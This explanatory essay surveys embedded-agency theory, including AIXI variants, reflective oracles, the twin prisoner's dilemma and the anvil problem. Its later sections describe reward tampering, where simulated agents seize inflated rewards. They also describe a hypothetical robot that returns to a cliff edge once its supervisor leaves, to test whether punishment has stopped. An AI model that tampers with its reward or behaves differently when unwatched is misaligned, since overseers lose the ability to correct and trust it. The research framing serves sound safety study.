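Space embedding keeps the large dualistic assumption that a separate machine with unlimited computing power runs the agent's code and delivers the result instantly. The environment can therefore change what the agent computes, but it doesn't run the code.

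### Agents that the environment computes

Orseau and Ring then remove the separate machine, so that the environment computes the agent along with everything else. They call the result space-time embedding, and define the best agent as follows:

$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) := \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

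The agent's initial program, $\pi_1$, can be at most $\tilde l$ bits long. After that, $\pi_t$ is whatever the agent's part of the environment contains at time $t$. The distribution $\rho$ describes the universe's behavior by giving the probability of each possible $\pi_t$ after everything that came before. The utility $u$ scores the history so far between 0 and 1, and $\gamma_t$ sets how much step $t$ counts. To find a program's value, one takes each possible next state, adds its score to the value of everything that follows, and averages the totals by their probabilities.

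Orseau and Ring's formula has a single $\arg\max$, over initial programs, whereas AIXI's has a $\max$ for every future action. Once the program is in place, the laws of the environment determine the rest, including how much computing the agent can do. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the programmers who write the initial program make a genuine choice, and add that these programmers are part of the environment too.

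One example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each live or dead. At every step, a live cell stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a particular pattern, its "heart". Its utility is 1 while the heart is intact and 0 once it is gone. The main danger is gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid and can destroy what they hit.

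Suppose the heart is a two-by-two block of live cells, which lasts forever if left alone because each cell has three live neighbours. Suppose also that the first 1,000 steps count equally and later ones not at all, and that the surroundings are equally likely to be empty or to contain a glider that will destroy the block after step 100. A block by itself then has an expected score of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Small patterns called eaters can absorb a glider and then recover their shape. If the square has room for an eater in the glider's path, the heart survives either way and the initial pattern scores 1. If $\tilde l$ is only four bits, only the block fits, and 0.55 is the best possible score.

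Gliders arrive from all sides at unpredictable times, so a fixed defence might not be enough. Orseau and Ring suggest that if $\tilde l$ is large enough, the agent may have to learn about its surroundings and react to them in sophisticated ways. The equation has no term for learning, so the best initial pattern will learn only if learning keeps the heart alive longer. The agent may also drift away from its original cells, and its boundary with the environment may blur or disappear.

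The equation avoids the puzzles of self-reference by scoring every program from outside. In the five-and-ten problem, a program that takes the ten scores higher than one that searches for proofs about itself. But Emmy can't use this solution, because she isn't outside. Ranking the programs also requires $\rho$, a model of the whole universe, and Orseau and Ring admit that we greatly lack insight into it.

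Wyeth and Hutter think this model seems to capture all the problems of being embedded, but it makes so few assumptions that they aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence. The Game of Life example supports their doubt, because a block with an eater beside it gets a perfect score and nobody would call it intelligent. For harder environments, the equation defines the best pattern but gives almost no indication of what that pattern would be like. AIXI can't be built either, but its definition separates prediction from choice, and theorists have used that separation to prove much about how it learns.

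### Worlds that contain the agent's equals

Other theorists have kept more of AIXI's structure and focused on its inability to consider a world that contains another AIXI. The difficulty appears in Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. If each could predict the other, the second player would avoid whatever the first was going to choose, and the first would foresee this and switch, so no pair of definite choices is consistent with both predictions. If each program tries to predict the other by running it, neither ever finishes.

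Game theorists let players randomize, but treat them as special objects that the description of a game has to list. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) aimed to treat players as ordinary parts of the environment, like rocks or clouds. They used an oracle, an imaginary device that a program can consult during a calculation. Given a machine and a probability $p$, the oracle answers whether the machine outputs 1 with a probability greater than $p$, even if that machine consults the same oracle. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

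The random answers prevent contradictions. For example, a machine could ask the oracle whether the machine will output 1 with a probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the machine would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and the oracle is allowed to answer at random in that case.

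An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. It describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1) - u(0) + 1}{2}$$

where $u(1)$ and $u(0)$ are the expected utilities of the two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is more than one half exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent asks the oracle about one half and does what the answer indicates. In Matching Pennies, the player who wants to match should choose heads if the opponent's chance of heads is above one half, and the other player should do the reverse. The only consistent answers have both players choosing heads half the time. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that their agents always play a Nash equilibrium.

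With such an oracle, theorists could build a version of AIXI whose hypotheses include worlds containing other agents like itself. This solves a problem about learning that the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993. Suppose each of two players has a list of strategies that the other might be using. The first player's best strategy may not be on the second player's list. Adding it changes what the second player expects, so the second player's best strategy may become one that isn't on the first player's list. Adding that one can start the process again. The players need a list that already contains the best strategies for any player who expects the other's strategy to be on it.

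*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs such a list, which also includes every computable strategy. Players who use it in an infinitely repeated known game eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. If they don't know the game, they can reach the same result by regularly picking a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and acting for a while as if it were true.

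No program can work out a reflective oracle's answers exactly, but Wyeth and colleagues show that the agents' strategies are limit-computable. This means a program can produce guesses that approach the right answer, although it can never tell how close they are. AIXI itself has no result this good, and Wyeth and Hutter call the reflective version an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. They also consider it a serious limitation that the agent still has unlimited computing power, which leaves it unclear how the agent would deal with improving itself.

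Another weakness is that all the agents must consult the same oracle. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each can pull over to the left or the right. They pass safely if both choose left or both choose right, and there are reflective oracles consistent with either outcome. Drivers who share an oracle have effectively agreed on a side before they meet, but real drivers would have to coordinate some other way.

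The agents of Fallenstein and colleagues also need a second program that gives the outcome of each action they might take. In the five-and-ten problem, this program would give ten dollars as the outcome of taking the ten, so the agent would take it. But the designer has to supply the program by deciding which part of the world counts as the agent's choice and what would happen if that choice were different, which nobody had done for Emmy.

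### An AIXI that predicts its own actions

Even reflective AIXI considers environments that take its actions as input. The most direct way to change this is to have the agent predict its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter found that people usually assumed without proof that this would fail, so they analysed such an agent, which they call joint AIXI.

Joint AIXI applies AIXI's method of prediction to a single sequence of alternating actions and observations, so each candidate program must predict the actions as well as the observations. When the agent considers an action, it gives more weight to programs that predicted that action, as if it had seen itself take it, and then predicts the next observation. The agent therefore treats its own actions as evidence about its environment.

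This creates a problem with realizability. Joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of the programs it considers, so its own behaviour lies outside its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter could not find a useful guarantee about what its actions would look like, so they assumed the worst case, in which an adversary picks them.

One test of this assumption uses a very simple environment, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and its reward is the number it chose. A person would notice this within a few rounds, but for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident that the reward will match the action. The probability it assigns to the whole series of correct rewards approaches zero as the series gets longer, while the probability ordinary AIXI assigns to the same series never falls below some fixed positive number. No program can generate this sequence of actions.

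The problem comes from candidate programs that never produce another symbol. Because of them, the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to less than 1. Normalisation rescales these probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose joint AIXI gives a probability of 0.7 to a matching reward, 0.001 to the wrong reward and the remaining 0.299 to no further output. Rescaling raises the probability of a match to 0.7 ÷ 0.701, or about 0.999.

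With this change, joint AIXI learns to predict any deterministic environment, even if an adversary picks the actions. So its original problem in the copying environment, at least in the long run, was that it expected the sequence to end, not that it expected the wrong reward. Wyeth and Hutter think a similar result is unlikely to hold for environments that involve chance, but the problem is still open.

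The negative result is also weaker than it sounds, because Wyeth and Hutter proved only that the predictor can fail when an adversary controls the agent's actions. This leaves open whether the agent fails when it controls them itself. A working joint AIXI might never choose the sequence that makes its predictions fail. If it settled on pressing 1 for ever in the copying environment, a very short program would generate the whole history from then on, and even the version without normalisation would learn to predict it. Nobody has shown whether it would settle on this.

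### Beliefs about universes

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also has agents predict their actions and observations together, but restores realizability. Its agents hold beliefs about what it calls universes. A universe $\lambda$ gives the probability of every possible history $h$, including the agent's own actions. The agent starts with a weight $w(\lambda)$ for each universe and predicts with the mixture

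$$\rho(h) = \sum_{\lambda} w(\lambda)\,\lambda(h)$$

The agent updates the mixture's weights after each action and after each observation. The mixture contains a model of the agent itself, which predicts its next action, and a model of the environment, which predicts what will follow.

These agents can learn about others by observing themselves. Suppose two robot vacuum cleaners in the same flat might run the same software. If one turns left at a table leg, it has some reason to expect the other to turn left there too. An agent whose beliefs about itself are independent of its beliefs about the environment can't draw this conclusion, and behaves exactly like a dualistic agent. An agent that favours simpler hypotheses has a reason to link these beliefs, because a universe with two copies of one agent has a shorter description than a universe with two different agents.

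Self-prediction can also make planning easier. AIXI works out the best action at every future step. An agent with a model of itself can instead compare only its present options and use the model to predict what it will do afterwards. Once the model has learned to predict an agent that looks one step ahead, looking one step ahead with that model amounts to looking two steps ahead. Further learning extends the lookahead in the same way. Under some conditions this approaches full planning, though one of the conditions does not hold for mixtures of the kind AIXI uses.

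The convergence theorem concerns prediction. Let $\lambda^*$ be the true universe, and suppose there is a number $C > 0$ such that

$$\rho(h) \ge C\,\lambda^*(h) \quad \text{for every finite history } h$$

Then, with probability 1, the agent's predictions about the entire future converge to the true universe's probabilities. This includes its predictions about its own actions and about other agents, even ones that are learning and making predictions about it. The inequality is the grain-of-truth condition, and it holds whenever the agent gives the true universe positive prior weight.

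The true environment of a dualistic agent is fixed, but an embedded agent is part of the true universe, so that universe depends on the agent's own starting weights over hypotheses. Changing the weights to include the true universe may therefore change which universe is true. Reflective oracles solve this problem too, as does a new universal predictor that the programs among its own hypotheses can use. Neither is computable, and any practical approximation would probably violate the condition that the weights include the true universe.

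The theorem also doesn't guarantee good decisions. To compare actions, the agent needs a prediction for each one, including those it is sure not to take. For those, the formula would again give 0/0. The theory avoids this by requiring every history to have nonzero probability, for example by including a universe in which everything happens at random. But the agent may still have badly wrong beliefs about actions it never takes. If it expects any change in its behaviour to be catastrophic, it will never change, and so never learn whether it was wrong. Demski and Garrabrant's agent that always takes the left path has the same problem.

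### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The link between an agent's beliefs about itself and about others matters most when it meets its own copy. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays once against an exact copy of itself and has conclusive proof that it is a copy. Each player wants only to maximize its own reward. The agent's rewards are:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
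| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

A causal reasoner judges an action by what it would cause. The agent's move can't affect the copy's, so the copy cooperates with some probability $q$ whatever the agent does. Cooperating is worth $2q$ and defecting is worth $3q + (1-q) = 1 + 2q$. Defecting is better by 1 for every value of $q$, so both players defect and get 1 each.

An evidential reasoner judges an action by the outcome it would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. Its copy makes the same choice, so it expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Both players therefore cooperate and get 2 each.

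An evidential reasoner should cooperate if it is more likely than not to be facing a copy, because cooperating gains a point against a copy and loses a point against an unrelated player, whatever that player does. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* applies this to two identical agents that play repeatedly, care only about the current round, and don't know that they are identical. Suppose each starts with a 10% belief that the other is a copy, and thinks that an unrelated player would have a 50% chance of defecting in each of the first few rounds. Both defect at first. Each time their moves match, they raise the probability that the other is a copy, to 47% after three rounds and 64% after four. Both cooperate from the fifth round on.

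Mutual cooperation isn't a Nash equilibrium, because either player could gain by defecting if the other's move stayed the same. The theory replaces Nash equilibrium with embedded equilibrium, in which each player's policy is best under an agreed rule for what the others would do if that player acted differently. If the rule is that others carry on as before, any Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium. Mutual cooperation is also an embedded equilibrium if the rule is that copies act alike, but the mathematics doesn't determine which rule is right.

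Causal decision theorists such as David Lewis object to the second rule because the agent's decision doesn't cause the copy's. If the copy is going to cooperate, the agent would get 3 points by defecting and 2 by cooperating, and if the copy is going to defect, the agent would get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. An evidential reasoner gives up a point in both cases because cooperating is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. Evidential twins do end up with more points than causal twins, but a causal theorist can reply that they were lucky to have opponents who cooperated, and that each of them still passed up a point.

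An example from the theory strengthens the objection. A dualistic agent can also learn to cooperate with its twin if it gives enough weight to the belief that it is in an environment where the other player's move copies its own. This belief is false, because the other player is a separate agent and neither sees the other's move in time to copy it. The minimum weight the dualistic agent must give this false belief is the same as the evidential agent must give the true belief that it faces a copy.

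The theory uses evidential reasoning partly because it allows more cooperation, and partly because language models and similar systems estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. Neither reason would persuade a causal theorist. The reflective-oracle agents of Fallenstein and colleagues reason causally and would defect against their twins. Both kinds of agent model a world that contains their equals, so being part of the world doesn't by itself determine whether an agent should reason evidentially or causally.

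The two sides agree more if the choice is between programs. A programmer who installs the same program in both players determines both moves, so even a causal reasoner would install one that cooperates. Orseau and Ring score initial programs in a world that can read and copy them, and a cooperating program would score higher under their equation here too. But if the installed program reasons causally and can still change its choice during the game, it will defect.

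## Why the three are confused: shared words and three kinds of dualism

None of these mathematical models requires the agent to have a body, but a reader of the first post on embedded agency asked whether the idea was related to embodied cognition. The question was reasonable because researchers had been using "situated", "embodied" and "embedded" in overlapping ways for almost thirty years, and critics in all three traditions called the view they opposed "Cartesian".

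### One vocabulary, several meanings

The phrase "embedded agents" is much older than the theory of embedded agency. In 1990 Kaelbling and Rosenschein, who developed situated-automata theory, used it for computer systems that sense and act on their environments. Kaelbling's 1993 definition of a situated agent covers much the same systems. Engineers already called the computers inside cars and washing machines "embedded". These agents were embedded in roughly the same sense, and they didn't have to reason about being part of their environments.

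Brian Cantwell Smith's *Situatedness/Embeddedness*, a draft encyclopedia entry from the late 1990s, treats the two words in its title as one subject. It lists being embodied as one feature of thinking on the situated view, along with being social, concrete, located, engaged and specific. The situated views it covers range widely. Some concern only words like "here" and "now", which refer to different places and times on different occasions. At the other extreme, some philosophers hold that what it is to be a chair may depend on circumstances.

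In one story, a cook had to make three quarters of a recipe that called for two thirds of a cup of cottage cheese. The cook measured out two thirds of a cup, flattened it into a circle and cut away a quarter, without having to work out that the answer was half a cup. This is a good example of the embedding thesis but not of embedded agency, because the cook doesn't have to predict a world that includes the cook's own reasoning.

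Robbins and Aydede instead make situated cognition the general category, with embodied and embedded cognition as kinds of it. They admit that this usage isn't standard, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also places embodied cognitive science within situated cognition. Under this usage, a person lying in bed with closed eyes and thinking about a lake is an example of offline embodiment, and therefore of situated cognition. This is odd to anyone who comes from robotics, because the person is ignoring the kind of present circumstances that Brooks's robots rely on.

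People writing about AIXI used both "embodied" and "embedded" for a single problem. In April 2014 Soares introduced Botworld, a simulated world for studying self-modifying agents "embedded in their environment". *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, another Soares post from that year, also describes ways to "embed" the agent. It concerns AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on program length and computing time, which a computer could in principle run. Soares considers two ways of wiring AIXItl into its world. If a builder connects its output to the motors, it can't modify itself, and it fails in situations where it would need to. If the builder connects its output to the registers that hold its program, it can rewrite itself, but it needs a lot more work before it becomes useful.

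The robot's shape does not affect this choice. "Embodied" here means only that AIXItl runs on a physical machine. When Wyeth and Hutter examined the commonly alleged failures of AIXI eleven years later, they called the subject embedded agency.

The same mix-up now occurs in discussions of language models. In *Embodied Cognition and the Tokenverse*, Congdon (2025) asks which of several terms from the philosophy of mind apply to AI agents. Congdon gives "embedded" a lukewarm "maybe", because there is still a clear line between the language model and its environment. But the embedding thesis allows such a line, since it requires only that the agent use structure in its surroundings. Congdon also observes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses to-do lists much as a person would, and counts this as *extended* cognition, meaning that the mind itself reaches outside the individual. That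 is a stronger claim than embedding, so an agent that qualifies as extended because of its to-do list ought to qualify as embedded too.

### From "naturalized" to "embedded"

Demski and Garrabrant published "Embedded Agents", the first post in their series, on 29 October 2018. A reader commented that the idea sounded similar in effect to embodied cognition, only more abstract, and asked whether the two had a recognized link.

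Someone from the group behind the theory replied that it was more closely related to bounded optimality and to the philosophical project of "naturalizing" concepts such as knowledge, which means explaining them as part of the natural world. The comparison with bounded optimality is imperfect, since Russell and Subramanian's programs still affect their environments only through their actions. The group had previously called its subject "naturalized agency", which would probably have caused less confusion with robotics. It changed the name because computer scientists kept asking what "naturalized" meant, and the answer was always "embedded".

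The reply called embodiment "less relevant" because it is about bodies, which embedded agents don't need. However, Demski had illustrated the post with drawings of robots.

Another commenter summarized the difference by saying that in embodied cognition, *the way* an agent is embodied matters to its thinking, while in embedded agency, *the fact* that it is embodied matters. This summary is helpful, and it fits the Cornell robot, which walked with only one version of its feet. But it uses "embodied" first to mean having a particular kind of body, and then to mean only being a physical thing.

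Embedded agents can't always ignore the details of their hardware, either. In Soares's game with the box of prizes, an agent with a more efficient processor might crack the box without overheating. The difference is that changing the processor doesn't remove the general problem, because some physical process still has to do the computing, and a theory of what the agent should do has to allow for the effects of that process.

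The translator slava meriton asked what "embedded" meant because Russian offered two words for it, one used for a chip in a laptop and the other for the integers within the real numbers. The chip turned out to be the better comparison, and slava meriton also confirmed that the word should suggest "built-in" and not "ingrained". "Built-in" would also suit the embedded agents of 1990. The word still meant much the same thing in 2018, but theorists were by then asking a different question about embedded agents.

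### What "Cartesian" means

Descartes held that the mind is a separate, non-physical thing. Hardly anyone in these debates believes that, so critics who call a theory Cartesian must mean something else. Robbins and Aydede, for example, quote van Gelder, who counts anyone as Cartesian who thinks the mind is an inner entity, even one made of brain states. By that standard, a neuroscientist who says that the mind is the brain is a Cartesian.

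The three traditions each object to a different separation:

| What is separate | What a dualist of this kind assumes | Example | Who objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking and the body | An explanation of thinking can leave out the details of the body | A symbol for a lake that retains nothing from the senses | Theorists of embodied cognition |
| Thinking and activity | Thinking is a distinct stage between perceiving and acting | Shakey's cycle of sensing, modelling, planning and acting | Researchers on situated agents |
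| The agent's computation and the world | The world the agent reasons about does not contain the process that does the reasoning | AIXI | Theorists of embedded agency |

In *Embodiment for Non-Cartesians*, Lemmen (1996) borrows Michael Wheeler's term "explanatory disembodiment" for the separation of thinking from the body. It is the principle that an explanation of how an agent thinks can safely ignore the details of the agent's physical embodiment. A person can accept this principle and still believe that thinking is entirely physical. Lemmen complains that even researchers who model the mind with artificial neural networks treat the body as only an input and output system.

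Separating thinking from activity affects how people understand even something as simple as a reflex. On the traditional account, an animal perceives, thinks and then acts, and a reflex is the same sequence without the thinking. Lemmen sides with the philosophers John Dewey and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who rejected this account and held that even a reflex is part of a continuous circuit running through both the animal and its environment.

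Smith lists these two separations as different assumptions of the classical view. That view was "abstract" because it treated physical realization and the material environment as secondary, and "detached" because it treated thinking as logically distinct from action. Smith writes that situated approaches reject *one or more* of the classical assumptions, so a researcher can reject one and keep the others.

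Placing the agent's computation outside the world differs from both because it is a simplification in a mathematical model, not a belief about real machines. Hutter doesn't suppose that a computer running an approximation of AIXI would be outside the world. The dispute is whether a theory that leaves out the computer's place in the world can still be a good guide.

In a forum post called *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob Bensinger argues that even AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, would be a physical object, so its environment could affect it in ways it couldn't detect, and it would have effects on its environment and itself that it didn't intend. Bensinger's objection to Solomonoff induction, AIXI's method of prediction, is therefore that it is Cartesian, not that it is uncomputable. Bensinger had earlier given three signs of this in AIXI, none of which a faster computer would fix: it has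 no way to represent its own death, its goals concern only its own inputs, and it doesn't try to improve itself.

### Why rejecting one dualism leaves the others

If all these separations go by the name "Cartesian", it is tempting to reason like this:

1. AIXI is Cartesian.
2. Researchers on embodied cognition and situated agents have found ways to do without the Cartesian picture.
3. Therefore they have found ways to do without what is wrong with AIXI.

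Lemmen's paper, written before AIXI existed, shows how natural it is to treat the separations as one. Lemmen describes a single "Cartesian cut" between the mental and the physical. The body is on the physical side with the rest of the world, so a mind on the other side needs neither a body nor a situation. For Lemmen, denying the cut implies that the mind is essentially embodied, and Brooks's robots have no cut between mind and body or between mind and world.

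In a footnote, Lemmen considers a physicalist who objects that minds are obviously parts of the physical world. Lemmen replies that the issue is instead whether a mind's activity is self-contained, or logically independent of any relationship to the world. The reply is fair, but it sets aside the fact that minds are part of the physical world, which is where Demski and Garrabrant start. They ask how an agent should choose, given that its choosing is itself an event in the world.

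Allen, Brooks's first layered robot, is a counterexample to the inference. It has no separate stage of thinking between its sonars and its motors, and its behaviour depends on the room it is in, so it meets Lemmen's standard. Yet an engineer can describe Allen's control system as a policy that receives sonar readings and sends motor commands. The description of the room needn't include Allen's circuits, and people walking past can't change its control layers. Someone can therefore reject the separation of thinking from the body and from activity, build a robot on that basis, and still describe it with a model as dualistic as AIXI.

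The same thing can happen when the agent is a person. John Wentworth's *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* (2019) describes an AI that tries to work out what its operator wants from keyboard input. Sometimes a cat walks across the keys, and the AI mistakes this input for the operator's. After a software update, it filters out the cat's input, along with some confusing but important messages from the operator. The AI could have an excellent theory of how hands and posture shape human thought and still make both mistakes, because it wrongly assumes that people have a well-defined output channel.

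The agent in the five-and-ten problem is a counterexample in the other direction. It is part of the universe it reasons about, but its reasoning is almost entirely detached from bodies and activity. A theorist can study how such an agent should choose without accepting any claim from embodied cognition or from Brooks.

Objecting to one of the two older separations also doesn't require objecting to the other. Brooks's example of an airline reservation system is situated but has no body, and Barsalou's theory applies to someone who thinks about a lake while doing nothing.

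The inference fails because "the world" changes meaning. When Lemmen says that a mind isn't separate from the world, "the world" means what an agent perceives, handles and responds to. When Demski and Garrabrant say it, the phrase means everything that exists, including the computer doing the reasoning. An agent can be in constant contact with its surroundings without knowing that it is one of the things in them.

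Robbins and Aydede give a better reason to expect the ideas to go together, at least in people. Using one's surroundings to save mental work depends heavily on looking at things and handling them, so embedding usually comes with embodiment. The cook, for example, needed hands and eyes to divide the cheese. But this is a fact about how people interact with their surroundings, and a coding agent can save itself work by writing to a file without hands or eyes. The point also concerns only the embedding thesis, so it gives no reason to expect a body to help with the problems of embedded agency.

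Giving AIXI a robot body would not repair it, though anyone who accepted the inference might try. When Hutter imagined AIXI in control of ASIMO, the formula stayed the same. If ASIMO could reach its own processor, the body would only give AIXI a new way to damage itself.

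## The three framings applied to the same machines

An AIXI in ASIMO's body would be physically embedded in the world, but so is every machine, including Allen, the Cornell robot and a pocket calculator. They all give off heat and can break. Machines differ in whether the designer's theory, or the machine's own model of the world, represents them as embedded.

A machine's model of itself needn't match the theory that describes it. Orseau and Ring's equation treats a block of cells in the Game of Life as part of its environment, but the block has no model of anything. Conversely, a robot might store facts about its own battery and processor while its designer describes it as a policy connected to its environment only by fixed channels.

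Whether a machine is situated or has a body depends on the machine itself, and some machines have only one of these features.

### Brooks's two machines

Brooks used two machines to show the difference between being situated and being embodied. An airline reservation system is situated because it handles thousands of requests per second and its answers change as its database changes. It has no body in Brooks's sense, because it interacts with the world only by sending and receiving messages. An industrial spray-painting robot of around 1990 has a body, and its control routines correct for gravity and noise. But it isn't situated, because it goes through a fixed series of movements without perceiving the shape of the object it is painting.

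Suppose a car door arrives on the painting line 20 centimetres out of place, and the robot paints the air beside it. A more accurate arm would not help, because the robot has no way to detect the door and adjust to it. The reservation system can fail for a similar reason. If two travel agents both see one seat left, the system may sell it twice unless it checks the record again at the moment of sale. Both machines fail because they act without checking the present circumstances, and research on situated agents explains this kind of failure.

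If the factory fits a heavier spray gun and nobody adjusts the control routines, the arm may sag and paint too low even when every door is in the right place. This failure depends on the details of the body, though calling correction for gravity "thinking" is a stretch.

Neither machine models itself as part of the world, and neither needs to. The reservation system's server can overheat, but an engineer can fit a fan, and the system doesn't choose among plans that would make the server hotter or cooler.

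### The anvil problem

Suppose a robot has a camera, a strong arm and a planner like AIXI, and there is an anvil within reach. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on its own head to see what happened, because it can't represent an outside event changing its own computation. This robot has a body, and it is situated under Kaelbling's definition, though not under Brooks's. Its camera may show both the anvil and the computer that runs its planner, but it has no hypothesis in which that computer produces its choices.

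*The Problem with AIXI* examines possible repairs in a dialogue between Bensinger and Xia, an imaginary defender of AIXI. Xia suggests adding a scanner that reads the robot's transistors, so the robot can learn how its hardware relates to its computations. Bensinger replies that the robot could predict the scanner's readings and still assume that its future actions will follow from its memories in the usual way. That assumption is part of AIXI's formula, so no amount of data can remove it.

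Xia then proposes that a person punish the robot slightly whenever it starts to lift the anvil. This might work for anvils, but a robot that rescues climbers has to work near cliffs, where its first serious mistake may destroy it. The robot would also learn to avoid only what its supervisors recognise as dangerous. If it noticed that punishments came from a person with a hand near a button, it might go to the cliff edge once the person had left, to test whether the punishments had stopped.

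Bensinger also holds that AIXI can't represent its own death, but there is a way to interpret the mathematics so that it can. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, start from the gap in the probabilities that also troubled joint AIXI, which comes from candidate programs that stop producing output. They treat this gap as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step:

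$$L(h,a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \xi(e \mid h,a)$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $a$ is the action, and each $e$ is a possible observation and reward. For an agent that maximizes reward, dying in this sense is equivalent to receiving a reward of 0 forever.

This makes the choice of reward scale important, even though subtracting a constant from all rewards normally doesn't change an agent's behaviour. Suppose the robot has ten steps left and expects 0.5 per step if it leaves the anvil alone, for a total of 5. It believes dropping the anvil has a 90% chance of killing it and a 10% chance of earning it 1 at every step, so dropping it is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1. The robot leaves the anvil alone. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, leaving the anvil alone is worth −5 and dropping it is worth 0, so the robot drops it. Martin and colleagues prove that a version of AIXI that already knows its environment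 tries to avoid death when rewards run from 0 to 1, and seeks it when they run from −1 to 0.

The robot with the anvil doesn't know its environment, so it has to estimate the 90% itself. It has never died, and its survival is evidence against every program that predicted its death. Martin and colleagues prove that as AIXI survives longer, its estimated chance of dying on its present course approaches zero, whatever the true risk. It may still assign a high chance of death to actions it hasn't taken. In their words, AIXI learns "that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". The robot might therefore rightly treat the anvil as dangerous, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it will.

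Another possible repair, which Fox mentions in *Anvil Problem*, is to redefine what AIXI does after an action it would not have chosen. Wyeth has worked out a version. Suppose engineers send small currents through the robot's processor, making it raise its left arm when its calculation called for the right. Under the usual definition, AIXI accepts "left" as its own past action and continues from there, like someone who takes over a game from a clumsy friend and learns nothing about the rules from the friend's mistakes.

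In Wyeth's version, the robot ignores its record of past actions and recalculates what it would have done, given what it observed. It can also see its arms through the camera. The calculation gives "right" but the camera shows "left", so the robot has a mismatch to explain. After enough gentle tampering, the simplest explanations will include some of the physics of its processor. They will also predict that a falling anvil would cause a permanent mismatch, so the robot will avoid the anvil.

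Wyeth proved that this agent copes with tampering as well as AIXI would if the tampering were part of its environment. The extension to anvils is an informal argument that requires a very good approximation to AIXI, and engineers who do the tampering before they give the robot a strong arm. Even then, the robot never comes to believe that its processor makes its choices, only that something in the world can interfere with them on the way to its arms. A robot can apparently act sensibly about its own hardware without an accurate model of its place in the world. It is also uncertain whether ordinary AIXI would drop the anvil, since Wyeth and Hutter found no solid proof that AIXI fails as an embedded agent.

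### A theorem prover that can read its own code

Suppose a theorem prover runs on a server with no network connection. Someone loads a conjecture and the program looks for a proof. Nothing relevant changes while it works, so it isn't situated, and it has no body in the sense that matters to theorists of embodied cognition. But it can read its own source code and prove things about that code.

This does no harm while the program only reports what it has proved, but it can cause trouble when the program uses those results to make choices. If it picks between two search methods by looking for proofs about what each would achieve, it could run into the five-and-ten problem and use the worse method. Demski and Garrabrant's warning about subsystems with their own goals also applies, because a prover might write helper programs to speed up its search. Cutting the network connection doesn't prevent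 either failure, since both arise inside the program.

The source code is also an incomplete self-model, because it describes the program but not the server. If a memory fault changes one instruction, every theorem about the source code is still true, but the server is no longer running that code. A prover with a perfect copy of its own code might, like AIXI, be unable to represent the possibility that a power cut could stop it.

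### An agent that can change its own score

Sutton and Barto put the reward outside the agent because the agent must not be able to rewrite it. But a software agent that works on a company's computers may be able to rewrite the program that scores its work, even though that program is outside the agent.

Researchers call this reward tampering, or wireheading. The second name comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a button to stimulate their brains through implanted electrodes and forgot to eat and sleep. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau studied a version in which an agent modelled on AIXI has a "delusion box" that lets it change its own inputs in any way.

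Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, call an agent dualistic if its actions directly affect only the state of the world. They call it partially embedded if its actions can also affect the machinery that turns that state into observations, beliefs and rewards. Such an agent might tamper with its reward, the rule that computes the reward, its observations, the process that produces them, its beliefs, or the rule for updating them.

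An agent has a reason to tamper only with things that affect its reward. Suppose a cleaning robot loses points for mess. If the robot's own camera measures the mess, covering that camera protects its score as well as cleaning does, but it gains nothing by covering it if a ceiling camera measures the mess instead. Bill Hibbard suggested basing rewards on the agent's model of the world, because covering a camera shouldn't convince a robot that the mess has gone. But a robot that can edit its own memory might change the stored belief.

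Majha and colleagues simulated four kinds of tampering, using an approximation to AIXI that moved around a grid looking for a reward dispenser. In one version, stepping on a blue square permanently set the reward to about $10^{16}$. The agents had limited computing power and sometimes missed the opportunity to tamper, but they took it consistently when they planned far enough ahead.

These agents didn't need to understand that they were tampering with their reward. To a dualistic planner, the blue square is just the most rewarding square on the grid. The anvil problem comes from something missing in AIXI's model of the world, but an agent with a perfect model would still have a reason to tamper with its reward and would be better at finding ways to do so.

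*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) compares agents with different objectives in a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants only diamonds, but the reward function at first gives 1 point for each rock and −1 for each diamond. A user corrects the reward function if the agent passes the user's square. The agent can also switch either number between 1 and −1 by stepping on a special square.

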